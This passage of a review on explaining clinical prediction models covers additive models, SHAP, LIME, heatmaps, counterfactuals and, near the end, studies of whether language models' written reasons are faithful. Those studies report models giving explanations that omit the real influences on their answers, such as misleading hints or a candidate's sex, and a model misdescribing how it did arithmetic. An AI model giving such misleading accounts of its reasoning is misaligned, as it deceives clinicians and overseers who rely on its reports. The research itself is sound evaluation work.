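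A curve can also show how a hospital records its data. An odd shape in the heart rate curve led the researchers to discover that nobody in the dataset had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Staff had apparently treated those rates as normal and entered them as zero.

Strictly additive models can't represent effects that depend on a combination of inputs, so the researchers also added terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of inputs, each shown as a heatmap. The explainable boosting machine, a widely used version of this design, builds its curves from many small decision trees.

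Doctors can read such curves fairly well. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann and colleagues report that doctors judged 83% of two-choice statements about them correctly, where guessing would have given about 50%. The doctors felt certain of their understanding despite their errors. The researchers also found that interpretability depended on how complex the curves were.

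*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable* is more pessimistic, reporting a user study in which models of this family gave limited and misleading explanations. One likely difficulty is that the same step on a curve changes the risk by different amounts for different patients. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises one patient's risk from 10% to 23%, but another's from 1% to less than 3%. A display for clinicians should therefore convert the curve's heights into risks.

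### The asthma case

The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as safer came from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients could safely be treated at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models the researchers tried. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.

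The researchers also tested a system that learned readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. The data supported the rule because hospitals had usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that they often seek care sooner.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by removing asthma from the inputs, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, which would make pregnancy look protective. The researchers therefore used logistic regression instead.

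Researchers had therefore found the problem in a readable rule years before anyone plotted a curve. When Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to one of the project's datasets, the asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. They also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it, which the original researchers had not recognised. They suspected the same cause, that these patients received earlier and more aggressive care.

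An expert can repair an additive model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The size of the increase has to come from medical judgement, because too few patients with asthma went without intensive treatment for the records to show it. The repaired model will probably look less accurate on the old data, since patients with asthma in that data did have better outcomes.

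Whether to repair the model depends on its use. In a 2022 talk, Caruana described the original pneumonia model as correct for an insurer but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, distinguish explaining a model from explaining the data behind it. The asthma term explains the model perfectly but not the data.

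### When inputs overlap

An additive model's curves describe that model exactly, but another model could predict equally well with different curves. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, describe the extreme case of two identical inputs. Training can give all the weight to either one, and the data provide no reason to prefer one. In a simulation, they replaced an input that directly affected the outcome with a related one that did not, and the prediction error rose only from 0.528 to 0.539.

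*InstaSHAP* (2025) trained five ordinary additive models on the same 30 inputs from MIMIC, a public hospital database. Their accuracy ranged only from 90.6% to 91.5%, but their curves varied more than those of models trained by a different procedure. The paper attributes much of this variation to correlations between inputs.

A team can check for this by training the model several times and overlaying the curves. A bump that appears in only one version isn't worth explaining. Zhang and colleagues likewise favour showing experts a set of good models instead of one.

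Overlap between inputs also limits what deleting terms from a model can fix. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) built an additive model that detected 75% of women's past heart attacks and 89% of men's. Across repeated runs, the gap averaged 12.8 percentage points. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of 4.3 points, because other inputs carried much of the same information.

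Adjusting the baseline for each sex as well reduced the gap to 1.0 point, but using separate decision thresholds for women and men reduced it to 1.3 points, and that method also works on a black box. The readable model helped show where the disparity came from, but the team didn't need it to fix the disparity.

### How much accuracy a readable model costs

On tables of clinical data, the loss in performance is often close to zero. The figures below are AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

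| Study | Outcome predicted | Additive model | Best black box | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caruana and colleagues | Death from pneumonia | 0.858 | 0.849 | 0.843 |
| Caruana and colleagues | Readmission within 30 days | 0.783 | 0.784 | 0.752 |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Past heart attack | 0.843 | 0.844 | 0.841 |

In *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Şakiroğlu and Çolak (2026) used 387,407 emergency visits to one American hospital to predict which patients would be admitted. They trained their models on earlier patients and tested them on later ones. After two hours of observation, the additive model had an AUC of 0.817, the black box 0.821 and logistic regression 0.742. The difference between the first two was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. Logistic regression did far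 worse, so a model needs to be able to fit curved relationships as well as be readable.

Other results are mixed. *Investigating Protective and Risk Factors and Predictive Insights*, on Aboriginal perinatal mental health, reports 0.821 for an additive model and 0.795 for the best black box. In *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes*, a black box beat logistic regression by 0.015, but the margin of error included zero. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) found that an additive model did perform worse than a black box, scoring 0.900 against 0.917. A black box also outperformed the readable score in *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2025), although the readable score was still substantially better than the one hospitals were using.

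Newer black boxes have not clearly changed this. Tabular foundation models are large networks that developers train on many tables and then apply to a new one with little or no further training. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026), one scored slightly higher than boosted trees, an older kind of black box, on small diabetes and heart datasets. But it scored lower than the trees on MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and on eICU, a database of intensive care patients (0.759 against 0.792).

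The choice of inputs can matter far more than the choice of model. Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested ten models on 442,067 survey respondents, and all ten scored about 0.89. The researchers then removed two inputs that usually come after someone suspects heart disease: a diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, and a chest CT scan. Every model's score fell by about 0.05, and the ten scores ended up within 0.0045 of each other. It therefore makes sense to check for such inputs before debating which type of model to use.

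None of this works for images, because an additive model needs inputs that are meaningful on their own, and a single pixel of a chest X-ray is not. Researchers have instead tried to build neural networks that are partly interpretable. *A Case-Based Interpretable Deep Learning Model for Classification of Mass Lesions in Digital Mammography* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that compares parts of a breast mass with examples from its training. The researchers saw no loss of accuracy in classifying the edges of masses. This is encouraging, but it is one narrow task, and a radiologist can see which examples the network matched but not why it matched them.

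### Describing a black box from outside

#### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when someone scrambles one of its inputs. For example, a developer takes test data with known outcomes and shuffles the lactate column, so that each patient gets another patient's value. She runs the model again and records how much the error rises. She repeats this for every input and ranks the inputs by the increase in error.

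Correlated inputs can reverse the ranking. Suppose lactate and heart rate are unrelated, and a score predicts an outcome perfectly by adding 4 points for each standard deviation of lactate and 3 for each standard deviation of heart rate. For either input, the squared difference between two random patients, measured in standard deviations, averages 2. Shuffling lactate therefore raises the mean squared error by 4² × 2 = 32, and shuffling heart rate raises it by 3² × 2 = 18.

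Now suppose the data include lactate twice, once from the laboratory and once from a bedside analyser, with identical values. Training splits the weight, giving 2 points to each. The predictions don't change, but the importances do:

| Input shuffled | Error added, lactate included once | Error added, lactate included twice |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory lactate | 32 | 8 |
| Bedside lactate | – | 8 |
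| Heart rate | 18 | 18 |
| Both lactates together | – | 32 |

Heart rate now comes first, although the model depends on lactate as much as before. Shuffling both lactate inputs together gives the correct ranking, so developers should group related inputs before ranking them. The same splitting can affect other measures of importance. Şakiroğlu and Çolak acknowledge that they entered arrival on foot and arrival by ambulance as separate inputs, which split how a patient arrived between two entries in their ranking.

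Shuffling also creates impossible patients, such as one with a laboratory lactate of 9 and a bedside lactate of 1. The training data included no one like this, so the model's errors on such patients are a poor guide to how it behaves with real ones. The ranking also doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers the predicted risk. Asthma could rank near the top for the pneumonia model without any sign that it lowered the predicted risk.

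#### Partial dependence

Partial dependence shows whether the model's average prediction rises or falls as an input changes. To draw the curve for age, the developer sets every patient's age to 40, leaves the other inputs alone and averages the model's predictions. She then does the same for 41, 42 and so on. The curve resembles one from an additive model, and *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* proves that when inputs are independent, these curves together form the best possible additive summary of a black-box model.

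Clinical inputs are rarely independent, however, so setting everyone's age to 40 produces 40-year-olds with the illnesses of 90-year-olds. Averaging can also hide opposite effects. In the pneumonia data, the combined term for age and cancer showed risk rising with age among patients without cancer but falling with age among those with it. A single averaged curve would mostly describe the larger group and could be badly wrong for the cancer patients.

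#### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a readable model that a developer trains to copy a black box's outputs and then reads. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) applies this idea to heart transplantation, turning black-box models into nomograms, charts that a doctor can use to work out a risk by hand.

The main check on a surrogate model is fidelity, meaning how closely its outputs match those of the original model. Average fidelity can be high even when the surrogate fails for a small group. If 2% of patients have a rare condition, a surrogate could leave that condition out and still match the original for almost everyone else. Developers should therefore measure fidelity separately for the groups they worry about.

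*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* takes a more favourable view. It turns explanations into predictors and measures how much accuracy they lose. The loss was small on its datasets, which the paper takes as support for pairing an accurate black box with explanations. This is reasonable when the black box is clearly better, but a small average loss doesn't rule out a large loss for a few patients.

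Bin Tareaf and colleagues tested explanation methods on their additive model, where they knew the true importance of each input. The ten inputs that LIME ranked highest had an overlap score of 0.45 with the true top ten, or about six in common, and more computation didn't improve the match.

Software mistakes are another danger. While developing *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, the researchers found that an obvious way of reading LIME's results had reversed the direction of every effect. They now run the code on a model whose output is known to rise with a certain input and check that the explanation agrees, a test any team could copy in an afternoon.

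#### Concept-based tests

A ranking of pixels would be useless for images, so some methods test for concepts that a person can name. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model that detects collapsed lungs relies on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. She collects X-rays with and without drains, records the network's internal activity for each, and finds the direction in that activity that best separates the two sets. She then measures whether shifting the activity slightly in that direction raises the predicted risk.

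The auditor has to think of a concept before she can test for it. Her examples may also differ in other ways. If the patients with drains were all lying down, the test could be measuring posture when she thinks it is measuring drains.

### Shortcuts in medical images

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data without being part of the disease. Shortcuts are a common reason models fail outside the setting where they were developed.

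DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) gave the best-known example in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. Developers had often trained detectors on X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so a detector could use any difference between the sources, such as the text markers on the film, to predict the disease. The detectors looked accurate on data like their training data but failed at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues used explanations to find out what the detectors relied on.

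In 2023, DeGrave and a larger group applied the approach to five models that classify images of skin lesions. They used a generative model to alter each image until the classifier changed its answer, then asked dermatologists what was different. The classifiers used the pigment patterns that dermatologists use, but also the colour balance of the photograph and the texture of the surrounding skin. Unlike the concept test, this method doesn't require the auditor to guess the shortcut in advance.

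More recent audits examine medical foundation models, which developers train on large collections of images and then adapt to many tasks. *Mammo-SAE* (2025) studied one such model for breast imaging using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of these features matched masses or calcium deposits, while others pointed to confounding factors. A shortcut in a foundation model could affect every tool built on it, so such audits seem worth the effort. But people have to infer what each feature means from the images that activate it, and they can be wrong.

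External validation is still the better way to find out whether a detector fails at other hospitals. The COVID-19 detectors' errors at new hospitals revealed a problem, and the explanations helped identify it. An audit can also come too late or miss a shortcut present in the data from every available hospital.

### Model cards and "model facts" labels

Model cards describe a model's purpose, training data and performance. American rules on health record software have required a form of them. *Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) recommends that cards in healthcare also specify the intended patients, care settings and known limitations. It also recommends that the accompanying record cover the demographics and illnesses of the patients in the training data, and the rules for including or excluding them. A "model facts" label, similar to a drug label, summarizes this kind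 of information for clinicians in about a page.

Cards and labels describe a whole tool, but they aren't explanations, because they don't show how inputs lead to outputs. A card for the pneumonia model could truthfully report good accuracy, even among patients with asthma, without showing that the model treated asthma as protective. The age curve, in turn, doesn't show whether the patients came from last year or from the 1990s, so a hospital would need the documentation to find out.

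### What each reader can use

Global explanations are most useful to developers, who can act on them. If a sepsis model gives great weight to something unrelated to the disease, developers can find the cause, correct the data or remove the input, and test the model again. They should investigate each surprising pattern, since it may reflect a fault, a real feature of the disease or an artifact of correlated inputs.

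A hospital buyer can use a description of the whole model to judge whether a tool suits local practice. In Şakiroğlu and Çolak's model, the strongest input was whether the patient had walked in, and the number of medicines dispensed in the emergency department ranked fifth. The model had learned to predict one hospital's past decisions to admit. A hospital with different ambulance services or prescribing habits has good reason to test the model locally before buying. The buyer should also ask for the model card to see the error rates for each group of patients.

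A description of the whole model mostly gives clinicians a few general cautions. In the pneumonia model, patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, had a lower predicted risk, probably because doctors hadn't ordered the test for people who looked well. A doctor who knows this will be wary of a low predicted risk when nobody has done the test.

A clinician can't tell from a global explanation whether a particular patient's score is wrong. Curves can show how the model generally treats a given lactate or blood pressure, but not whether a seizure raised this patient's lactate or someone mistyped the blood pressure. In either case, a 40% sepsis score could follow every curve exactly and still mislead her. To look for that kind of mistake, she needs at least to know which of the patient's values raised the score.

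## Explaining a single output

A doctor who sees a 40% sepsis score may want to know which of the patient's values raised it. Feature attribution methods show this by dividing the score among the inputs. Other local methods highlight part of an image, find a change to the input that would have altered the output, or retrieve similar past patients. A language model can also write out reasons for its advice. Any of these explanations can be unfaithful to how the model produced its output, so a team needs to know how each method works and how to test it.

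### Dividing a risk among its inputs

SHAP, a widely used attribution method, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players who earned it together. The inputs are the players, and the prediction is the payout. Suppose a simplified sepsis model uses only two inputs:

| Lactate | Blood pressure | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 10% |
| High | Normal | 25% |
| Normal | Low | 15% |
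| High | Low | 40% |

A patient with both abnormal findings has a risk 30 points above the baseline of 10%. If lactate comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 25%, which is 15 points. If it comes after blood pressure, it raises the risk from 15% to 40%, which is 25 points. The rule averages the two and credits lactate with 20 points. Blood pressure adds 5 points if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, so it gets 10.

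The general formula for the share of input i, its Shapley value, is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The sum runs over every such set. v(S) is the model's prediction when it has only the inputs in S, so the second bracket is how much adding i changes the prediction. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, S is either empty or contains the other input, and each case has a weight of one half.

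Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up a share for each input, only one has a certain set of desirable properties, including that the shares account for the whole prediction.

But the shares don't show how inputs combine. In the example, high lactate alone adds 15 points and low blood pressure alone adds 5, so 10 of the 30 points arise only when both are present. The rule splits those 10 equally, which brings lactate's share to 20. A doctor who knows that a seizure raised the lactate might subtract those 20 points and conclude that the risk is 20%, but the model predicts 15% for a patient with normal lactate and low blood pressure.

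The shares also depend on the comparison group. If the developer compares this patient with intensive care patients who all have low blood pressure and normal lactate, the starting risk is 15%. Lactate then gets 25 points and blood pressure gets none, because hers is low too. Both sets of figures are correct, so the screen should state which patients the comparison uses.

#### What SHAP approximates

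An exact calculation needs a prediction for every subset of the inputs, and 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets. Most models also can't make a prediction with an input missing. The general-purpose version of SHAP therefore uses a sample of the subsets and fills in the missing inputs with values from other patients. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), its approximations assume that the inputs are independent and the model is linear. Clinical inputs are often related to one another, and black-box models are usually nonlinear.

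Suppose, as before, that the data include identical lactate results from the laboratory and the bedside, but the model uses only the laboratory value, which raises a patient's predicted risk by 15 points. If the method fills gaps as though the inputs were independent, the laboratory value gets all 15 points and the bedside value gets none. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) instead defines v(S) as the expected output given the inputs in S. Under that definition, each value gets 7.5 points because the laboratory value can be inferred from the bedside value.

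The first answer describes the model's arithmetic, and the second describes how informative each reading is. The first is more useful to a doctor looking for a faulty input, because the second might lead her to check a bedside analyser that had no effect on the score.

### How LIME differs

LIME doesn't consider every order in which the inputs could arrive. It imitates the black box with a simple model that only needs to work for patients similar to this one:

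1. The software makes many altered copies of the patient's data.
2. It runs the black box on each copy.
3. It gives more weight to copies that resemble the patient.
4. It fits a linear model to the predictions and reports the weight of each input.

The sepsis example has only four possible copies. If all four count equally, LIME credits lactate with 20 points and blood pressure with 10, as SHAP does, but its linear model predicts 37.5% for this patient instead of 40%. If the copies closest to the patient count far more than the others, the shares approach 25 and 15, which add up to 40 points, although the patient's prediction is only 30 points above the baseline. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) identifies this as a basic difference between the methods, since LIME doesn't guarantee that its shares divide up the prediction exactly.

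The developer has to decide how similar a copy must be to the patient's record to count, and the patient's data don't determine this choice. LIME also usually generates its copies at random, so two runs on the same patient can give different explanations.

The methods can disagree more seriously. For example, a model might predict a 40% risk if lactate, blood pressure, or both are abnormal, and 10% otherwise. For a patient with both abnormal, SHAP gives each input 15 percentage points. LIME, if it uses only close copies of the patient's record, gives each almost nothing, because correcting one abnormal value leaves the predicted risk at 40%. A doctor couldn't tell from either display that one abnormal value is enough for a 40% prediction.

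Before showing either display to clinicians, a team can look for such errors by running the method on a model the team can already interpret, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues did with LIME.

An attribution describes only the model, so even a perfectly faithful one doesn't show that lactate causes the illness. Lactate rises when tissues lack oxygen, so a drug that merely removed it from the blood would lower the score and leave the infection untreated.

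### Heatmaps

Shares for individual pixels would mean little to a radiologist, so imaging tools usually display a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output. The simplest kind shows how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

Grad-CAM, a common alternative, works on larger areas. An image network passes a picture through layers of filters, and the last of these layers produces a stack of small grids. Each grid records where in the image one learned pattern appears. To explain a diagnosis of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), the method:

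1. calculates how strongly the pneumothorax score would respond to a small increase in each cell of each grid
2. averages these responses across a grid to give that grid one weight
3. multiplies every grid by its weight, adds the grids together and discards negative values
4. stretches the result to the size of the X-ray and colours it

The map is coarse because the grid in a typical network has 7 × 7 cells, each covering about a fiftieth of the image. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* attributes the popularity of such methods to their simplicity, since developers can apply Grad-CAM without altering or retraining the network.

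Because the third step adds the grids together, a highlighted region shows where the network responded but not which pattern it responded to. One grid may respond to the edge of a collapsed lung and another to plastic tubing. If a chest drain lies across the collapsed lung, the map can look the same whether the network detected the disease or the treatment. This is one reason Ghassemi and colleagues doubt that heatmaps can support decisions about individual patients.

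#### Tests that scramble the network

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of whether a heatmap depends on the network at all. In one, they replaced the network's learned settings with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. If a method's maps stay the same when developers train the network on CT scans with shuffled diagnoses, the method can't be explaining how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

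The two tests used everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed both. Guided Backprop, a gradient method that ignores negative signals, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps hardly changed even when the whole network was random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without learning from data. On a medical scan, a map like this can look convincing because it traces the organs neatly.

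*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes depends on the task. It trained networks to classify only one of the two objects in each image, and Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and passed. A team should therefore run the tests on its own network and images instead of relying on a published list of methods that passed. Passing is also weak evidence that a map is a good explanation, because a map can change when the network changes and still explain the network poorly.

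#### Tests on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020). They checked whether each method's maps located the disease, changed when the network was randomised, stayed similar after retraining, and stayed similar for a different type of network. Every method failed at least one test.

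To measure how well the maps located the disease, they compared the maps with regions that experts had marked. The scores below are higher when a map covers more of the disease and less of other areas, and 1 is perfect.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays in the test set | 1,068 | 1,486 |
| Heatmaps, worst to best | 0.024–0.224 | 0.160–0.519 |
| Average disease location in other patients | 0.142 | 0.465 |
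| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row, the most damaging to these methods, comes from one map of where the disease tends to be, used for every patient. For pneumonia, that map outperformed seven of the eight methods. If a radiologist needs to know where the disease is, the tool should use a network trained to locate it, as Arun and colleagues recommend.

XRAI, a method that highlights whole regions, located disease best but failed the randomisation test on both sets of X-rays. Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop passed, although Guided Backprop had failed in the earlier study. Its results may differ partly because Arun and colleagues used a different pass mark, under which a map had to change as much as it would for a different patient's X-ray.

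Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues later compared heatmaps with radiologists in a 2022 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They evaluated seven methods, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that the test covered ten common conditions on chest X-rays and that all seven methods consistently did worse than the radiologists.

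These studies show that heatmaps locate disease poorly, but a heatmap can do so and still be faithful to the network. If a network detects pneumothorax from the chest drain, a faithful heatmap should highlight the drain and would therefore score badly. A poor score could mean either that the heatmap is unfaithful or that the network has learned a shortcut.

Retraining tests have a similar ambiguity. In the pneumothorax test, XRAI's maps were the most consistent, but their similarity across two training runs of the same type of network was only 0.643, where 1 means identical. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) reports 0.116 for Grad-CAM on a transformer, a newer type of network, while another method reached 0.71. The maps should differ if the retrained networks learned to use different features, which they may have. Still, a doctor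 would have reason to discount a map that changes this much whenever the vendor retrains the network.

A more direct test of faithfulness keeps only the most highlighted parts of an image and measures how far the network's original prediction returns. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* did this with chest X-rays in 2024. Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below the 0.683 for a random selection of pixels, and the best method scored 0.735. The paper advises caution with the measure, because Grad-CAM's maps looked more focused than maps that scored higher. The cut-up images are unlike any X-ray, so the test may well be at fault. But a map's focused appearance is weak evidence that it is faithful, since an edge detector's output can look convincing too.

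More recent work has done little to close these gaps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 systematic review, found 14 studies. Five checked only whether their explanations looked plausible, and none tested the effect on people reading the scans. In one benchmark covered by the review, the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell on the lesion only 41% of the time. *MedicalPatchNet*, also from 2026, uses a network that processes an X-ray patch by patch, so its display comes from the classification itself rather than a separate heatmap method. This should improve faithfulness, but the display still shows only where the network found evidence, not what the evidence was.

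### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. Suppose the hospital treats patients whose predicted risk is above 20%. In the original two-input model, the patient with a 40% risk would have had a risk of 15% if her lactate had been normal, and the tool would not have recommended treatment. Normal blood pressure would have lowered her risk only to 25%, still above the threshold. A doctor who knows about the seizure can see that the recommendation depends on the lactate.

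Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by entering the new value and running the model again, which makes it easier to verify than a heatmap. But a true counterfactual may still leave out most of what matters. With 30 inputs, many changes could bring the risk below 20%, and the software has to select which to show. Programs usually look for the smallest change, so someone has to decide whether a small fall in lactate counts as smaller than a ten-point rise in blood pressure.

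Developers also have to exclude changes that make no sense. Telling a doctor that the risk would be lower if the patient were 30 years younger gives her nothing to check or act on. A counterfactual also isn't treatment advice, since it describes how the score would change, not how the patient would respond.

Counterfactuals for images are harder to interpret because a second model generates the altered picture and may change several things at once. In DeGrave's audit of skin classifiers, dermatologists had to work out what had changed. That is reasonable for an audit, but a doctor is unlikely to have time for it during a consultation.

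### Similar past cases

A tool can also show earlier patients who resemble this one and what happened to them. The doctor might learn that 8 of the 20 most similar patients had sepsis. She can compare their records with her patient's and may notice an important difference, for example that most of them had recently had surgery and her patient had not.

Whether a display of similar patients explains the model depends on how the tool chooses them. If it searches for people of similar age with similar blood results, the display is useful background but gives no information about the model. The tool could instead look for patients whose data produce similar activity inside the network. That gives some idea of which patients the model treats alike, although the model may not use those cases to calculate its output.

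Some models calculate their output by comparison. One mammography network compares parts of a breast mass with training examples, so those examples are part of the calculation, not added afterward. For other models, a developer can retrain without the displayed cases and see whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, those cases had little individual influence on it.

Similar cases are easy for clinicians to understand, but they can make weak evidence look strong. If 8 of 20 similar patients had sepsis, the true rate among such patients could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The user also has to guess how the cases are similar. Two X-rays may match because both show pneumonia or because both came from the same portable machine.

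### Written reasons from language models

Large language models are neural networks that generate text one small piece at a time. When a model gives medical advice, it can add a fluent rationale that mentions the patient's lactate and blood pressure. The model generates this rationale the same way it generates the advice. Training rewards text that is likely or that people rate highly, and a rationale can be both without accurately reporting what happened inside the network.

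A model's stated reasons can influence its answer only if it generates them before the answer, in what is known as a chain of thought. They can influence it because the model uses all the text so far to produce the next piece. But the answer can also depend on calculations inside the network that never appear in the text.

Barez, Wu and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026). The steps must matter to the answer, the conclusion must depend on them, no critical factor may be missing, and the reasoning must be sound. The last condition is debatable, as they partly admit, because a model that reasons badly could still report its reasoning accurately.

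Earlier studies have found cases where a model's explanation did not match how it reached its answer. In one, researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that part of the answer came from something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When they asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method children learn at school, carrying the one. Other studies documented models that made a mistake in one step and later corrected it without saying so. For instance, a model might miscalculate a length as 16 and then use the correct value of 13.

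Barez and colleagues estimate that 14 of 35 recent medical AI papers that used chains of thought relied on them as a genuine account of the model's reasoning. The count is approximate because a language model classified the papers.

#### Comparing stated reasons with real influences

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) measures how faithful a model's explanations are by changing one fact in a question at a time. A second language model rewrites the question, for example making the patient older and keeping everything else the same. The researchers record how much each change shifts the answers and how often the explanations cite that fact. Faithful explanations should cite influential facts often and others rarely, so the score is the correlation between a fact's effect on the answers and how often it is cited.

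A hiring question illustrates the problem. GPT-3.5 chose a woman over a man for a nursing job in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' sexes, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age and skills, but never sex.

They found misleading explanations for medical questions too. In one case, changing the patient's mental status affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers more than changing any other fact, but its explanations never mentioned mental status. A doctor reading them would have had no reason to check whether that observation was correct.

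#### Removing the stated reasons

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Each model gave up to five reasons for its answer and quoted the words in the question that supported each one. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

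They also report that removing a reason improved answers more often than it harmed them, and take this as a sign that the models invented reasons afterwards. The data support this less well than it sounds, because the improvement rate covers only questions that a model had first answered wrongly, and ChatGPT had answered only eight wrongly. Across all 100 questions, accuracy fell slightly for every model, so removals spoiled more answers than they fixed.

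*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) ran a similar test on six models, mostly small or openly available, using 150 exam questions. Each model listed five clinical concepts as the basis for its answer. Removing a concept from the question changed the answer 23.3% of the time, with a rate of 21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models reach correct answers through shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards.

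A simpler explanation is that a clear case may contain more evidence than the model needs. A clear case of sepsis may include fever, confusion, low blood pressure and a high lactate. A model, like a doctor, could use all four and still give the same answer without any one of them. This is like the rule in which either abnormal value is enough, but with four values instead of two. An unsure model may change its answer after almost any deletion, and is also wrong more often. The lower rates that Bolla and colleagues found for easy questions and for consistent answers fit this explanation.

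Some of the changes may also be random. The least accurate model gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs on an unaltered question, so it might have changed some answers with nothing removed. Removal tests are therefore better at showing that a stated reason wasn't necessary than at showing that the model ignored it. They would be more informative if researchers also removed several related facts together and repeated the unaltered question for comparison.

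The study also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts. Even a single model's repeated answers shared only 3% to 13% of their concepts, which suggests that the measure counts different wordings as different concepts. The low overlap between models is therefore weak evidence that they agreed for unrelated reasons.

#### Adding a misleading hint

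Tests with hints give clearer evidence, because the researchers know what they added. Afolabi and colleagues added a sentence to the end of each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's did about half the time.

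Claude's greater openness didn't stop it from following the hint, but that openness would still help a doctor see that the advice repeated a suggestion and wasn't an independent opinion. On a ward, the hint might be the phrase "probably a urinary infection" in a referral letter. A model that adopts the suggestion and then justifies it from the blood results would appear to confirm the referring doctor's guess.

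Earlier studies of general questions found similar omissions. Barez and colleagues cite one in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, since a model may omit a hint for brevity. That is a fair caution about the exact rates, but a clinician would still be missing the information.

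At least one weakness has nearly disappeared. In 2023, researchers could bias models by always putting the correct answer in the same position in the examples they supplied. When Afolabi and colleagues later tried this, it had almost no effect. Results for older models may therefore not apply to a new one, so a team has to repeat the tests on the version it plans to use.

All these medical tests used multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to see whether an answer has changed. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate such models. It also notes that the existing clinical test doesn't cover free text or patients followed over time, which are closer to the notes and letters a clinical tool would handle.

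An unfaithful rationale can still be a good argument. If a model recommends antibiotics because the patient has a fever, low blood pressure and a rising lactate, a doctor can check those findings and decide whether they justify treatment, however the model reached its advice. This may be why step-by-step reasons helped physicians judge a language model's answers in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. But the doctor can't use the rationale to rule out influences it doesn't mention.

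### Matching the method to the question

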